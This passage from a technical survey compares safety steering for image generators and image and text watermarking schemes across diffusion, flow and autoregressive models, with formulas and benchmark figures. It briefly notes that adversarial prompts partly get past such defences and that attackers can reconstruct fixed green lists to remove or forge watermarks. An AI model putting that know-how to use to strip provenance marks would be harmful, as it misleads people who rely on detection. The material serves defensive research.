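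Every generator uses the same auditor and the same inpainter, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Only the last operation had to change for flow models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the system uses null-text inversion, which adjusts the vectors of the empty prompt until the model itself would reproduce the repair. This relies on the diffusion noise schedule, so for flow models Dhoot and colleagues used the straight-line formula instead, mixing the encoded repair with noise in the proportions for the current t. Below t = 0.25, they insert the repair without adding noise.

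GuardPaint removed a smaller share of the successful attacks on FLUX.1-dev than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With one kind of adversarial prompt, the success rate fell from 7.00% to 1.79% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (a 74% reduction), but only from 8.25% to 6.99% on Flux (15%). With another kind, it fell from 4.25% to 2.44% on Flux. The rates without the defence come from an existing benchmark, not new runs, so small differences may partly reflect differences in setup.

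Dhoot and colleagues also describe a failure specific to flow models. If the system repairs the picture too early, the generator partly overrides the repair and leaves a blurred or incoherent patch. This is probably because the flow version changes the picture but not the text input, so the generator still follows the unsafe prompt. Null-text inversion also adjusts the model's input to favour the repair. The flow version is also slower, taking about 20 seconds per audited step compared with 7 or 8 on the older models.

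### Guidance on image tokens

An autoregressive image model has no noise prediction or velocity to correct, so Han and colleagues, who used Safe Latent Diffusion as a baseline for their own erasure method, applied it to LlamaGen by intervening in the prediction of each token. This reduced the number of detected body parts on I2P from 269 to 233, or from 101 to 78 when harmless parts such as feet are excluded. Van Gogh's style was almost as recognisable as before.

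Their explanation is that a diffusion model works on the whole image at once, so a correction can spread safety information across all of it. LlamaGen predicts one small patch at a time, and a single patch can't hold much of that information. For instance, a patch of skin could belong to a face or a naked body.

However, guidance does not require a whole image. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as a change to a probability distribution:

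p_safe(x) ∝ p(x | prompt) · exp(−λ · log p(unsafe | x))

This makes an output less likely the more it points to the unsafe concept. Nothing in the formula requires x to be a noisy image. For a single token, Bayes' rule says that p(unsafe | token) is proportional to p(token | unsafe) / p(token | ∅), with the earlier tokens held fixed throughout. In logits, the corrected prediction is then

z(prompt) − λ · [z(unsafe) − z(∅)]

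Suppose the next token is either skin or fabric. The model gives skin a probability of 0.8 for the user's prompt, 0.9 for the unsafe concept and 0.5 for the empty prompt. With λ = 1, the weight for skin is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.44 and the weight for fabric is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1. After normalization, the probability of skin falls from 0.8 to 0.31.

In the situation Han and colleagues describe, the unsafe concept barely changes the prediction for a token, so the correction is weak. But each prediction depends on all the tokens before it, and small changes add up over hundreds of tokens. Obliviate, the erasure method for Janus-Pro and similar models, trains on this kind of difference between logits and removes most nudity. Single-token predictions must therefore contain a usable signal, at least when training can collect it over a whole image.

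The object tests by Han and colleagues also count against their explanation. When they used Safe Latent Diffusion to remove one of five kinds of object, a classifier recognised the other four only about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. If an intervention meant to remove cars also destroys pictures of cats, its signal is not too weak, and its scale is more likely to be wrong. Their appendix describes applying the method to LlamaGen's logits with all other settings unchanged, although the main text describes an intervention on the model's internal vectors. Schramowski and colleagues chose those settings for predictions that stay roughly between −1 and 1, and logits can differ by much more.

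Generation order is probably a more serious obstacle than patch size. LlamaGen samples each token once, so guidance can't remove an unsafe shape that has already formed. Momentum has no purpose because no position is sampled twice, and a ten-step warm-up would only leave the first ten tokens unprotected. Other run-time methods may work better. CRE, which edits activations, removed far more nudity from LlamaGen's pictures, but when the targets were objects, most remained recognisable.

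*ScaleErasure* (2026) applies guidance to logits in next-scale models, where every step covers the whole picture. It first selects the logits that are most relevant to the unsafe concept. For those, it replaces the user's prompt in the guidance formula with a safe concept and subtracts the pull of the unsafe one. With equal strengths β for both, the standard guidance formula becomes

z(∅) + β · [z(safe) − z(unsafe)]

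The other logits keep their ordinary guidance. The method needs two extra network runs per guided step, but it doesn't guide the later half of the scales, which limits the added time. Guiding early fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that most of the concept signal in Infinity lies in the first two scales. It also reverses the warm-up of Safe Latent Diffusion, since a next-scale model can't revise its coarse maps later.

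### What "model-agnostic" covers

Azam and colleagues call their method model-agnostic. Dhoot and colleagues describe theirs as plug-and-play across seven architectures, although their setup lists five models. The tests cover a narrower range than these terms suggest.

| Method | Diffusion | Flow | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | FLUX.1-dev, tested by Huang and colleagues | LlamaGen, tested by Han and colleagues |
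| AEGIS | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 | FLUX.1-dev | – |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | SDXL | Four versions of Flux | – |
| GuardPaint | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev | – |

For three of the four versions of Flux, Azam and colleagues show example pictures but no rates. These versions share an architecture, so the same learned W can serve all of them. The method also raised SDXL's safety score from 43.0 to 93.0, but SDXL has different layers and heads and would need a new W, so "model-agnostic" can refer only to the procedure, not to W itself.

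None of the three newer methods in the table has been tested on a token-based generator. AEGIS would be the easiest to try, since Infinity and LlamaGen also have attention heads. GuardPaint needs an intermediate image that shows the whole scene. A next-scale model could supply a coarse one, but LlamaGen has only the top rows of the image until late in sampling.

The table includes no masked generators, but they may suit guidance better than LlamaGen does, because a correction to the logits would affect the whole unfinished part of the image at every pass. The correction would have to start in the first passes, before the sampler has accepted any unsafe tokens.

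## Noise-pattern watermarks moved from diffusion to flow models

Unlike steering, which corrects a generator while it samples, a noise-pattern watermark changes only the random noise at the start. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such in-generation watermarks with post-hoc ones, which a program adds to a finished picture. Flow models also start from Gaussian noise, so a developer can embed the same watermark in Flux as in Stable Diffusion. Detecting the watermark is harder than embedding it, because the detector has only the picture and must estimate the starting noise by inversion.

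### Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading

Tree-Ring, from Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, hides its pattern in the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves from broad to fine. The method takes a disc M that contains the broadest waves and sets their strengths to a key k, a set of concentric rings with one constant value on each. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, so the rings stay in place. To check a picture, the detector inverts it without knowing the prompt, takes the Fourier transform y of the recovered noise, and computes the average distance to the key:

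d = (1/|M|) · Σ |k_i − y_i|

A small distance means that the picture carries the watermark. Tree-Ring also promises a controlled false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues assume that inverting an unmarked picture gives Gaussian noise, with a variance σ² that they estimate from the picture. The score

η = (1/σ²) · Σ |k_i − y_i|²

then follows a known distribution (noncentral chi-squared), which gives the probability that an unmarked picture would score so low by chance.

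Wen and colleagues found that the assumption held well on a diffusion model, but it needs checking again for every new model and inversion method. In *FARI*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the recovered noise contain faint outlines of the picture. Outlines are broad structures and the ring also lies among the broad waves, so these errors may overlap with the ring. A threshold measured on many unmarked pictures is therefore safer than one calculated from the formula.

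Gaussian Shading, a method from 2024, hides a message instead of a fixed pattern. Li (2026), in *RAIN*, sets out the steps. The program repeats each message bit many times and encrypts the result with a stream cipher, which turns it into bits that look like coin tosses. Each encrypted bit then decides whether one value of the starting noise is negative or positive, while the size of the value stays random. If the bit is 1 and the program has drawn −0.7, for example, it uses 0.7. With l bits per value, the program divides the Gaussian into 2^l equally likely intervals:

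I_i = (Φ⁻¹(i/2^l), Φ⁻¹((i+1)/2^l)]

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Two bits per value give four intervals, with boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The usual setting is one bit per value, which determines its sign. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 noise values, enough for 64 copies of each bit in a 256-bit message. The detector recovers the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote for each message bit.

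Because the encrypted bits look random, the marked noise follows the same Gaussian distribution as ordinary noise, so marked pictures follow the same distribution as unmarked ones. This guarantee depends only on the input noise, so it carries over to flow models without a new proof. The false-positive rate also carries over, because each bit decrypted from an unmarked picture matches the message with a probability of one half, whatever noise the inversion recovers. An unmarked picture therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 167 or more of the 256 bits.

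However, whether the distribution stays unchanged depends on how the service handles its keys. According to *CLUE-MARK* (2024), the original code drew a fresh key and a fresh nonce, a number that varies the cipher's output, for every picture. A detector given an unknown picture would not have them. *CLUE-MARK* fixed both in its tests. When the key, nonce and message are all the same, every picture starts from noise with the same pattern of signs. Each picture still looks ordinary, but a large collection varies less than a collection of unmarked pictures. Later schemes use different codes to address this problem, which is the same for diffusion and flow models.

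### Where inversion goes wrong

Inversion is approximate because the detector cannot exactly retrace the sampler's steps. Each step back towards the noise requires the network's prediction at the noisier point, which the detector has not reached yet, so it uses the prediction at the current point.

Suppose a flow sampler takes one value from noise to image in two steps. It starts at −1, where the velocity is −2, and moves to −1 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0. The velocity there is −4, so it ends at 0 − 0.5 × (−4) = 2. To recover the noise, the detector works backward from 2. If the network predicts −4 at both 2 and 0, inversion goes from 2 to 0 to −2 and misses the true noise by 1. If the velocity were −3 throughout, the sampler would go from −1 to 0.5 to 2, and inversion would retrace that path exactly. Straight paths should therefore make inversion easier.

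Guidance adds another error, because the generator uses the prompt and the detector usually doesn't have it. In *OSI*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary inversion recovered 92.6% of the signs from untouched Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures with guidance off, and 85.6% at the common guidance strength of 7.5.

The largest errors come from changes to the picture after generation, which inversion can magnify. If an image feature has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the generator shrinks noise tenfold to produce it, and inversion must enlarge the feature tenfold to recover the noise. A distortion of 0.05 in the feature then becomes an error of 0.5 in the noise.

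### Tree-Ring on Flux

Umrajkar and Singh's comparison of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev is consistent with this on unaltered images. The detector found every watermark, and inversion recovered the noise more accurately on Flux. Without a prompt, the mean squared error was 0.106 on Flux and 0.132 on Stable Diffusion, although Flux used 28 steps and Stable Diffusion used 50.

The distances to the ring differ in scale between the two models, so only their ratios are comparable. The average distance was 22.8 for marked images and 39.4 for unmarked ones on Flux, and 45.6 and 79.3 on Stable Diffusion. In both cases the marked distance is about 58% of the unmarked one.

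Blur raises the squared error on Flux to about 1.6. That is worse than guessing zero everywhere, which would give an error of 1 because the noise has a variance of 1. Guessing fresh random noise would give 2. The average distance to the ring is also past the 1% cut-off, so the detector probably misses most of the blurred images.

A squared error also indicates how many signs are right, which matters for Gaussian Shading. If the recovered noise is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and has correlation ρ with the true noise, then

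squared error = 2 · (1 − ρ)

share of correct signs = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Yang and colleagues measured an error of 0.205 on untouched images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. This gives a ρ of 0.90 and predicts 85.4% correct signs, matching what Chen and colleagues found with the same sampler. An error of 1.6 gives a ρ of 0.2 and 56% correct signs. With 64 copies of each bit and independent errors, a majority vote would still be right about 85% of the time, above the about 65% needed for detection. By this estimate, Gaussian Shading would survive a blur on Flux that defeats Tree-Ring, though Umrajkar and Singh tested only Tree-Ring.

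### Whether straight paths lose information

Umrajkar and Singh put most of the blame on the straight paths of rectified flow. The mathematics does not support this. Dividing a noisy image by the weight of its clean part gives, for both families,

x_0 + s · noise

In diffusion, s is √(1 − ā_t) / √ā_t, and in rectified flow it is t / (1 − t). A pixel with a clean value of 2, noise of −1 and s = 0.75 has the rescaled value 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 in both. Deterministic samplers for both families also follow the same equation, in which the rescaled image moves in the direction of the predicted noise as s changes. So perfect diffusion and flow models trained on the same images would turn the same starting noise into the same picture.

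"Straight" describes the lines between paired images and noise in training. The model averages over many of these lines, so its sampling paths bend. The paths can't merge, because the velocity at a given point and time has only one value, so two different starting noises can't lead to exactly the same compressed image. Finite steps and imperfect networks can still cause differences between families of real models, but these are approximation errors, not information lost because the path is straight.

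Yang and colleagues ran the best experimental test, applying the Tree-Ring watermark to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model. Their method, FARI, replaces ordinary inversion with a trained network that estimates the noise in one step. The table shows the share of watermarks detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Change to the image | SD 2.1, ordinary inversion | SD 2.1, FARI | SD 3.5 Medium, ordinary inversion | SD 3.5 Medium, FARI |
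|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 99.8% |
| JPEG compression | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 72.6% | 97.9% | 0.9% | 91.7% |
| Random crop | 100% | 100% | 36.4% | 99.8% |
| Brightness | 96.0% | 99.3% | 51.2% | 98.5% |

Ordinary inversion fails on the flow model for nearly every kind of distortion, so the problem that Umrajkar and Singh found is not limited to Flux. But FARI detects 95.2% of the watermarks in the same kind of blurred images, so the ring must still leave a detectable trace that ordinary inversion misses.

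Diffusion models can also have large errors in the recovered noise. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, blur raised the squared error from 0.205 to 1.017, but ordinary inversion still detected 99.7% of the Tree-Ring watermarks. Tree-Ring needs only the low-frequency part of the noise, which can be recovered well even when the error averaged over the whole noise array is large.

The same collapse can occur in a diffusion model. SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate in one step, has a U-Net and no rectified flow. On this model, ordinary one-step inversion found 56.1% of Tree-Ring watermarks in untouched images and 0.1% after blur. FARI raised these figures to 99.8% and 68.3%.

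Tests by Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion for Gaussian Shading. Averaged over nine distortions, ordinary inversion recovered 66.2% of individual signs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 61.2% on SDXL and 58.1% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. More than half of the drop therefore occurs between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which are both diffusion models. The sampler also affects accuracy. On undistorted SDXL images, accuracy was 85.2% when generation and inversion both used DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler, but 78.5% when generation used a different sampler.

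None of this explains why ordinary inversion does so much worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on 2.1. One possible reason is that 3.5's compressed image has 16 channels instead of 4, and the extra channels may hold fine detail that blur and compression easily disturb. This is a guess, and testing it would require a matched pair of models.

### Training a detector on distorted images

FARI and OSI, the method of Chen and colleagues, are both based on the idea that a watermark detector doesn't need a perfect copy of the starting noise. Each trains a network on distorted pictures whose starting noise is known, so that the network learns to ignore the distortions.

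FARI draws random noise, generates a picture from it, distorts the picture and encodes the result. A small LoRA added to the generator's network then learns to estimate the original noise in one step. The generator's original weights do not change, and the LoRA is active only during detection, so the pictures stay the same. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, FARI outperformed ordinary 50-step inversion after about 20 minutes of training on one GPU.

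FARI needs training on distorted images to outperform ordinary inversion. Without it, FARI detected 91.9% of Tree-Ring watermarks on average, compared with 96.6% for ordinary inversion and 99.7% for the full method. The training also helps with types of distortion it didn't include. When Yang and colleagues left one type out and tested on it, the noise error was still lower than with no distortions in training. They did not test rotation or scaling.

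OSI predicts only the sign of each noise value, which is all that Gaussian Shading uses. OSI retrains the image encoder and a copy of the generator's main network on about 72,000 pairs of noise and images, which takes 15 hours on eight GPUs. The same network failed to learn when Chen and colleagues trained it from random weights.

| Gaussian Shading on Stable Diffusion 3.5, distorted images | Copies of each bit | Ordinary inversion | Trained detector |
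|---|---|---|---|
| OSI | 1 | 58.1% | 63.5% |
| OSI | 64 | 85.7% | 95.5% |
| FARI, Medium version | 128 | 91.8% | 95.2% |

The table shows the percentage of correct bits, averaged over the distortions. The rows for OSI and FARI are not directly comparable because the two teams used different image sizes and distortion settings. Added noise was the hardest case for FARI, which raised accuracy from 77.8% to 87.7%. The averages are not detection rates, but they are far above the detection threshold for a long message. Identifying the user who made a picture requires more matching bits, about 72% for a million users with 256-bit messages and a one-in-a-million chance of naming anyone by mistake.

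On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a developer could also gain accuracy without any training by repeating the message more times. At full resolution, the model has 16 × 128 × 128 = 262,144 noise values, sixteen times as many as Stable Diffusion 2.1 at its usual size, so a 256-bit message could appear 1,024 times. With 58.1% of signs correct and independent errors, a majority vote across the copies would almost always give the right value for each bit. Errors in neighbouring values are probably not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

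Both methods restore much of the watermark's robustness on a flow model, but only the procedure carries over, because each generator needs its own trained detector. For Tree-Ring, the retrained detector also makes false positives a concern again, because a network trained to minimise squared error tends to give estimates closer to zero than real noise. Yang and colleagues set their threshold from 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked images and extrapolated to the 0.1% rate. They also note that a one-step detector could help an attacker, who would no longer have to calculate through dozens of inversion steps to find a change that removes the watermark.

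Li goes further and removes the generator's network from detection. His detector, RAIN, uses a small separate network to estimate the typical noise behind a picture rather than the exact noise. By his count, it needs 47 times less computation than FARI or OSI. He reasons that several noises may lead to nearly the same picture, and that their median will usually have the right signs. This fails for values that could equally well have been positive or negative, so repetition has to compensate for those errors. Li tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so we don't yet know whether such a small network can estimate a flow model's noise.

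### What the generator has to provide

These schemes work if the sampler starts from random noise whose distribution the developer knows, if that noise largely determines the picture, and if enough of the noise can be recovered from the picture, even after someone has compressed or blurred it. Diffusion and flow models with deterministic samplers meet the first two conditions equally well, and the experiments above all concern the third.

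Random samplers break the second condition. The original diffusion sampler adds fresh noise during sampling, so the same starting noise can lead to many pictures, and different starting noises can lead to the same picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FARI, like other watermarks that depend on inversion, fails with such samplers. The same problem can arise in flow models, because a developer can add randomness to their sampling too.

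Few-step models can meet the first two conditions and still make the third hard to meet. A one-step generator turns each starting noise into a single picture, but it does so in one large jump that ordinary inversion reverses poorly, as with SDXL-Turbo. A trained detector helps because it learns the jump directly. Few-step samplers that add fresh noise between steps have the same problem as other random samplers.

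An autoregressive model has no starting noise to mark. It uses a random number for each token, and a developer could try to hide a message in those numbers, but a token reveals little about the number that produced it. Suppose the model gives "skin" a probability of 0.8 and "fabric" 0.2, and the sampler chooses skin whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.8. A hidden bit of 0 restricts the number to the lower half of the range, which always gives skin. A bit of 1 restricts it to the upper half, which still gives skin 60% of the time. The detector would also need the probability of 0.8, which depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens, whereas Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading don't need the prompt.

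Masked generators start every picture from the same grid of identical placeholders and, like autoregressive generators, introduce randomness when they choose tokens. Watermarks for both families therefore act on the choice of tokens. Red-green watermarks, for example, favour some tokens over others.

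## Text watermarks moved to diffusion language models

The best-known way to hide a signal in a text's choice of tokens is the red-green watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 for models that generate text from left to right.

### The red-green test

Before the model picks each token, a program combines the previous token, or the previous few, with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator marks a share γ of the vocabulary, usually a quarter or a half, as green and the rest as red. The program then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. This makes the model pick green tokens more often when several tokens would fit, but if only one fits, the model still picks it whatever its colour.

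The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position from the tokens before it and counts how many tokens are green. In a text of n tokens written without the key, chance alone makes about γ · n of them green. A binomial test gives the probability of a count at least as high as the one found. For long texts, this is nearly the same as computing

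z = (green tokens − γ · n) / √(n · γ · (1 − γ))

For example, a 200-token text with a γ of 0.25 would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the watermark raises the green share to 0.55 throughout the text, the count is 110 and z is about 9.8, which practically never happens by chance.

When a diffusion language model such as LLaDA writes a token, the preceding tokens may still be missing. Suppose the program adds no boost when they are, and only a fifth of the tokens had their context available when the model wrote them. (A completely random order would give this share for a context of four tokens, because the marked token has to be written last of the five.) The watermark then acts on 40 tokens, of which 22 turn out green. Another 40 of the remaining 160 are green by chance, and the total of 62 gives a z of about 2. A detector with a false-positive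 rate of 1% requires a z of about 2.3, so it would miss more than half of these texts.

In real models, more than a fifth of tokens have their context in place when that context is a single token. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *DMark* that 67% of LLaDA's tokens had their left neighbour in place. In the illustration, that share would give a z of about 6.6, enough for reliable detection. But when they applied the watermark only where the left neighbour existed, the detector found 49.6% to 71.2% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, across three models and two kinds of text. One reason for the difference is that the illustration assumes the watermark strongly affects every token it reaches. Wu and colleagues ran LLaDA at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, so their boost of 2 could change the choice only if a green token scored less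 than 2 below the top token.

### Averaging over tokens that are still missing

The left neighbour may be unknown, but the model's probabilities for the hidden positions show what it is likely to be. Gloaguen and colleagues used this information to rewrite the watermark as an optimisation problem. Let p_t be the model's own probabilities at position t and q_t the watermarked ones. The task is to

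maximise the expected share of green tokens under q, subject to KL(q_t, p_t) ≤ ε at every position t

The limit ε on the KL divergence is meant to protect the quality of the text. The solution has the form

q_t ∝ p_t · exp(δ_t · α_t)

where α_t is a list with one number per token. Each number measures how fast the expected count of green tokens grows as that token becomes more likely at position t. If the context is one preceding token, let G be a table with a 1 wherever the column's token is green after the row's token. A first approximation to the solution is then

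q_t ∝ p_t · exp(δ · Gᵀ p_{t−1}) · exp(δ · G p_{t+1})

The first exponential is the usual boost to green tokens, averaged over the possible left neighbours. The second boosts tokens that would make the likely next token green.

For example, suppose the model has to choose between "city" and "town", which it considers equally likely. The previous word is still hidden, and the model gives "old" a probability of 0.7 and "new" a probability of 0.3. If "city" is green only after "old" and "town" only after "new", a δ of 4 adds 2.8 to the score of "city" and 1.2 to that of "town". If the model also gives "hall" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, and "hall" is green after "town" but not after "city", "town" gains another 2.4. Its total gain is then 3.6, and its probability rises from 50% to 69%.

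The method that Gloaguen and colleagues recommend departs from the theorem, so its support comes more from test results than from the proof of optimality. It uses a constant δ in place of the limit ε, stops after the first approximation, and considers only the 50 most likely tokens and contexts. Enforcing the limit made detection much worse at the same text quality. They attribute this to KL divergence being a poor measure of quality. If two words are equally good and one is green, always choosing the green one doesn't make the text worse, but it produces a large divergence.

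On LLaDA and Dream, another open diffusion language model, the new method's detector found 99% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate with each of three kinds of context. The naive approach, which marks only tokens whose context already exists, reached 49% to 83%. The texts averaged 275 tokens for LLaDA and 213 for Dream. The new method needed about 50 tokens to match the detection rate that the naive one reached with about 350.

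The effect on quality varied more. With the previous token as context, Dream's average score on six benchmarks fell only from 50.4% to 50.1%, while the naive watermark cut it to 35.8%. LLaDA's average fell from 59.4% to 56.0%, about the same as with the naive watermark. With other contexts, LLaDA lost up to 5.7 points, more than with the naive watermark. The first implementation added 9 milliseconds per token, and an optimised one ran about as fast as the naive watermark.

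The watermark signal was stronger when the model filled several positions per step, which companies do to make these models faster. The formula treats the whole answer as drawn at once, and generation with fewer steps is closer to that. Low temperatures weaken the signal. At temperature 0, one token has all the probability, and multiplying the probabilities by an exponential can't change that.

The watermark remained easy to detect in 300-token texts after up to 30% of the words were randomly deleted or replaced. It survived even better when the replacements were chosen to fit the context, probably because averaging over likely neighbours also partly marks likely variants of the text. Paraphrasing and translation into Chinese and back weakened it more, though some of the signal was recovered with longer texts.

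### False positives and the fixed green list

The detector is unchanged, so its protection against false accusations carries over. The green count depends only on the text and the key, so the order in which a model writes cannot affect how often the test flags human-written text. Generation order does affect the chance of detecting watermarked text, which the new sampling rule had to restore.

Gloaguen and colleagues checked the false-positive rate on 10,000 unmarked passages with 100 different keys. At a nominal rate of 1%, the highest rate for any key was 1.7% with a one-token context and 1.1% with a two-token context. They had changed the scheme slightly by drawing each token's colour independently instead of fixing the exact size of every green list. This makes the binomial test exact, but the difference is negligible for a large vocabulary.

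Unigram, a 2023 scheme, is simpler because it ignores context and uses one green list for every position and every text. Generation order doesn't matter, so Unigram works on a diffusion language model without changes. However, its worst key flagged 17% of the unmarked passages at the same nominal 1% false-positive rate. If the list happens to contain many common words, ordinary writing looks marked, and more text doesn't average this out. When the list changes with the context, a common word is on it in some contexts and off it in others, so the bias mostly cancels.

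The fixed list is also less secure. Earlier research showed that an attacker can reconstruct it almost exactly from a model's output. The attacker can then remove the watermark, or forge it by writing text full of green words and passing it off as the model's. PatternMark, an extension that alternates between two colours according to a pattern, relies on one fixed division of the vocabulary and has the same weakness. At equal text quality, the watermarks from both schemes were harder to detect than those from the method of Gloaguen and colleagues.

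Using context reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Attacks on the original red-green watermark have succeeded when the context was short, and the diffusion version is open to the same attacks because it has the same detector. The settings recommended for LLaDA and Dream use one or two neighbouring tokens. A longer context would be safer but harder to predict while most of the text is hidden.

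### Guessing the neighbours

DMark solves the same problem with less calculation. If the left neighbour is missing, it uses the model's most likely prediction instead. It also applies a backward green list, made up of the tokens that would turn the right neighbour green. The resulting bias differs from that of Gloaguen and colleagues' formula only when a neighbour is unknown, since averaging over a known token changes nothing. If the model predicts "the" before "network" but later writes "neural", the watermark will have used the wrong green list.

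Wu and colleagues tested the two ideas separately and together on texts of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Method | LLaDA, web text | LLaDA, answers | Dream, web text | Dream, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour, only if present | 49.6% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Left neighbour, present or guessed | 54.2% | 76.0% | 70.3% | 79.3% |
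| Both neighbours, only if present | 74.2% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Both neighbours, present or guessed | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Using the right-hand neighbour helps more than guessing the left-hand one. The model usually writes one token of a neighbouring pair before the other, and with both lists, the earlier token can always determine which words are boosted for the later one. With the forward list alone, a pair written from right to left carries no signal. Tightening the false-alarm rate to 0.5% reduced the share of LLaDA's web texts that the full method detected from 92.0% to 80.0%. DMark also works at temperature 0, because it adds the boost to the raw scores before the sampler picks the highest.

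DMark needs extra memory because it stores the colour of every token after every other token, which lets it look up backward lists quickly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 10 billion entries. *LR-DWM* (Raban, Fetaya and Chechik, 2026) reports that DMark's peak GPU memory was nearly twice that of the unmarked model.

LR-DWM avoids the table by using two keys. One turns the left neighbour into a green list, and the other turns the right neighbour into a second, unrelated list. If a neighbour is missing, the program ignores it. The detector gives each token +1 if it is on both lists, 0 if it is on one, and −1 if it is on neither, then adds up the scores. Raban and colleagues set the scale for this new test on human-written texts because neighbouring scores share tokens and are not quite independent. The false-positive rate therefore depends partly on whether those texts resemble the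 ones being checked.

In their measurements, LR-DWM needed little more time or memory than the unmarked model, while the method of Gloaguen and colleagues was slower. At 99% detection on LLaDA, the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts it, was 3.32 for LR-DWM, 3.28 for DMark and 6.14 for the averaging method. However, the averaging method had to run at a higher temperature, which worsens LLaDA's text even without a watermark.

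The two-key design should give a weaker signal, though. DMark tests each pair of neighbours once and can always influence the result. LR-DWM tests each pair twice, once with each key, but can influence only the test for the token written second. The other test adds noise, which divides z by about 1.4 at the same bias strength. The nearly equal perplexities can't confirm or rule out this difference, because each has a standard error of about 0.6.

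### Signals tied to position or to the whole text

A developer can tie the green list to a token's position in the text instead of predicting missing neighbours, because the position is known even when other tokens are hidden. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a red-green scheme of this kind. Copying only part of a text changes the numbering, so the detector tries a set of offsets and reports a watermark if any of them gives a z-score above 4. Each extra offset adds a chance of a false alarm, but unwatermarked text scores above 4 only about once in 30,000 tries, so even 100 offsets would keep the false-alarm rate near 0.3%. An offset shifts the whole text, so inserting a word in the middle still leaves one half misaligned.

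Zhao (2026), in *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models*, gives up position as well. Secret hash functions assign each token to a few numbered buckets, with a plus or minus sign in each. Adding up the signs over a text of N tokens and dividing by √N gives a list of totals h, called a sketch. The key also contains a target direction u, a list of plus and minus ones, and the detector computes

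score = 2 · ⟨u, h⟩ − λ · ‖h‖²

The first term rewards agreement with the target, while the second penalises totals that are too large. During generation, the program estimates the final sketch from the tokens already written and the probabilities at the hidden positions, then favours tokens that move the estimate towards the target. It can favour a word early on and disfavour it once the word's buckets have passed their targets, so the watermark has no fixed list of favoured words. As λ approaches zero, however, the watermark becomes very similar to Unigram.

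Shuffling the words would leave the score unchanged, and each edit can shift it only by a limited amount. Zhao also proves that an unmarked text exceeds a threshold τ with a probability of at most exp(−λτ/2), so a threshold of 9.2/λ keeps false positives below 1%. But this probability is an average over randomly drawn keys, whereas a company would probably use one key for many texts. Unigram's worst key shows how far a single key can differ from the average. The sketch reduces this risk by balancing the signs of common tokens, and the paper recommends setting the threshold on real unmarked text. The paper reports no experiments, so the method's detection rate and its effect on quality are unknown.

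### Watermarking a block at once

*TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) places the watermark signal in combinations of tokens. Suppose two positions each have two equally likely tokens, A and B. In one secret state the watermark favours the pairs AA and BB, and in another it favours AB and BA. Each position still has A half the time, but a detector given the state can recognise the pattern in the pairs.

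TIDEmark lets the model finish a block and saves the probabilities the model used to draw each token. It then searches for a joint distribution over the block and the secret states. This distribution should make high-scoring pairs as likely as possible while leaving the saved probabilities at every position unchanged. Searching over all combinations of tokens would take far too long, so the method scores only pairs linked in a chain or another tree, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the block. Finally, it redraws the block from this joint distribution.

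Luxembourg and colleagues prove that this watermark is distortion-free, meaning that each position keeps its saved probabilities when averaged over the secret states. The words can still fit together badly. Suppose the model gave "New" and "Los" equal probability, wrote "New", and then wrote "York" with near certainty. Redrawing both words from the saved probabilities can produce "Los York". Watermarking tokens as the model writes them lets later steps adapt to the changes, but the proof doesn't cover this version.

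The proof also doesn't cover the version with the best results, which adds a "tilt" towards high-scoring pairs. On news summaries, the distortion-free chain reached a detection rate of 63.5% with LLaDA and 50.5% with the newer LLaDA 2.1, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The tilt raised these rates to 89.0% and 99.0%, with little loss in ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. Code is harder to watermark because often only one token is correct at a given point. On code, the tilted chain reached a detection rate of 82.4% with LLaDA, but the code's similarity to the correct solution fell from 58.0 to 51.9.

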